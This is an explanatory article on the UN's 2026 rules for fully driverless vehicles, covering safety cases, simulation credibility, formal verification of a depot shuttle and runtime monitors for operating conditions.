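In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The two texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, but not drones or warehouse robots.

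The rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of vehicles in use and a safety case than on fixed pass/fail tests, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence showing that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must combine simulation with tests on tracks and real roads. The simulation tools must meet "strict credibility criteria" (UN News, 2026). A proposed amendment from June 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would also require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

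A formal proof could support a narrow claim in such a safety case. For a slow shuttle in a depot, the claim might be that it never hits a fixed obstacle on its way from a parking bay to the gate. The proof would establish this for the model. The manufacturer would still have to show that the 3D scene matches the depot, that the shuttle moves as the model predicts, and that the network responds to real photographs as it does to rendered images. Other evidence would have to cover people and vehicles moving around the depot.

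The shuttle would also need to detect when conditions no longer match the proof, for instance after snowfall. Mitra and colleagues describe monitors that predict whether a vehicle is about to leave its permitted operating conditions, using only quantities the vehicle can measure while driving. Researchers have demonstrated these monitors on driving and aircraft systems.

An assessor would probably examine the verifier as critically as any other simulation tool. The manufacturer would then have to fix or document the gap in the published proofs for clipped triangles, and show that rounding errors in the network verifier cannot change its result.
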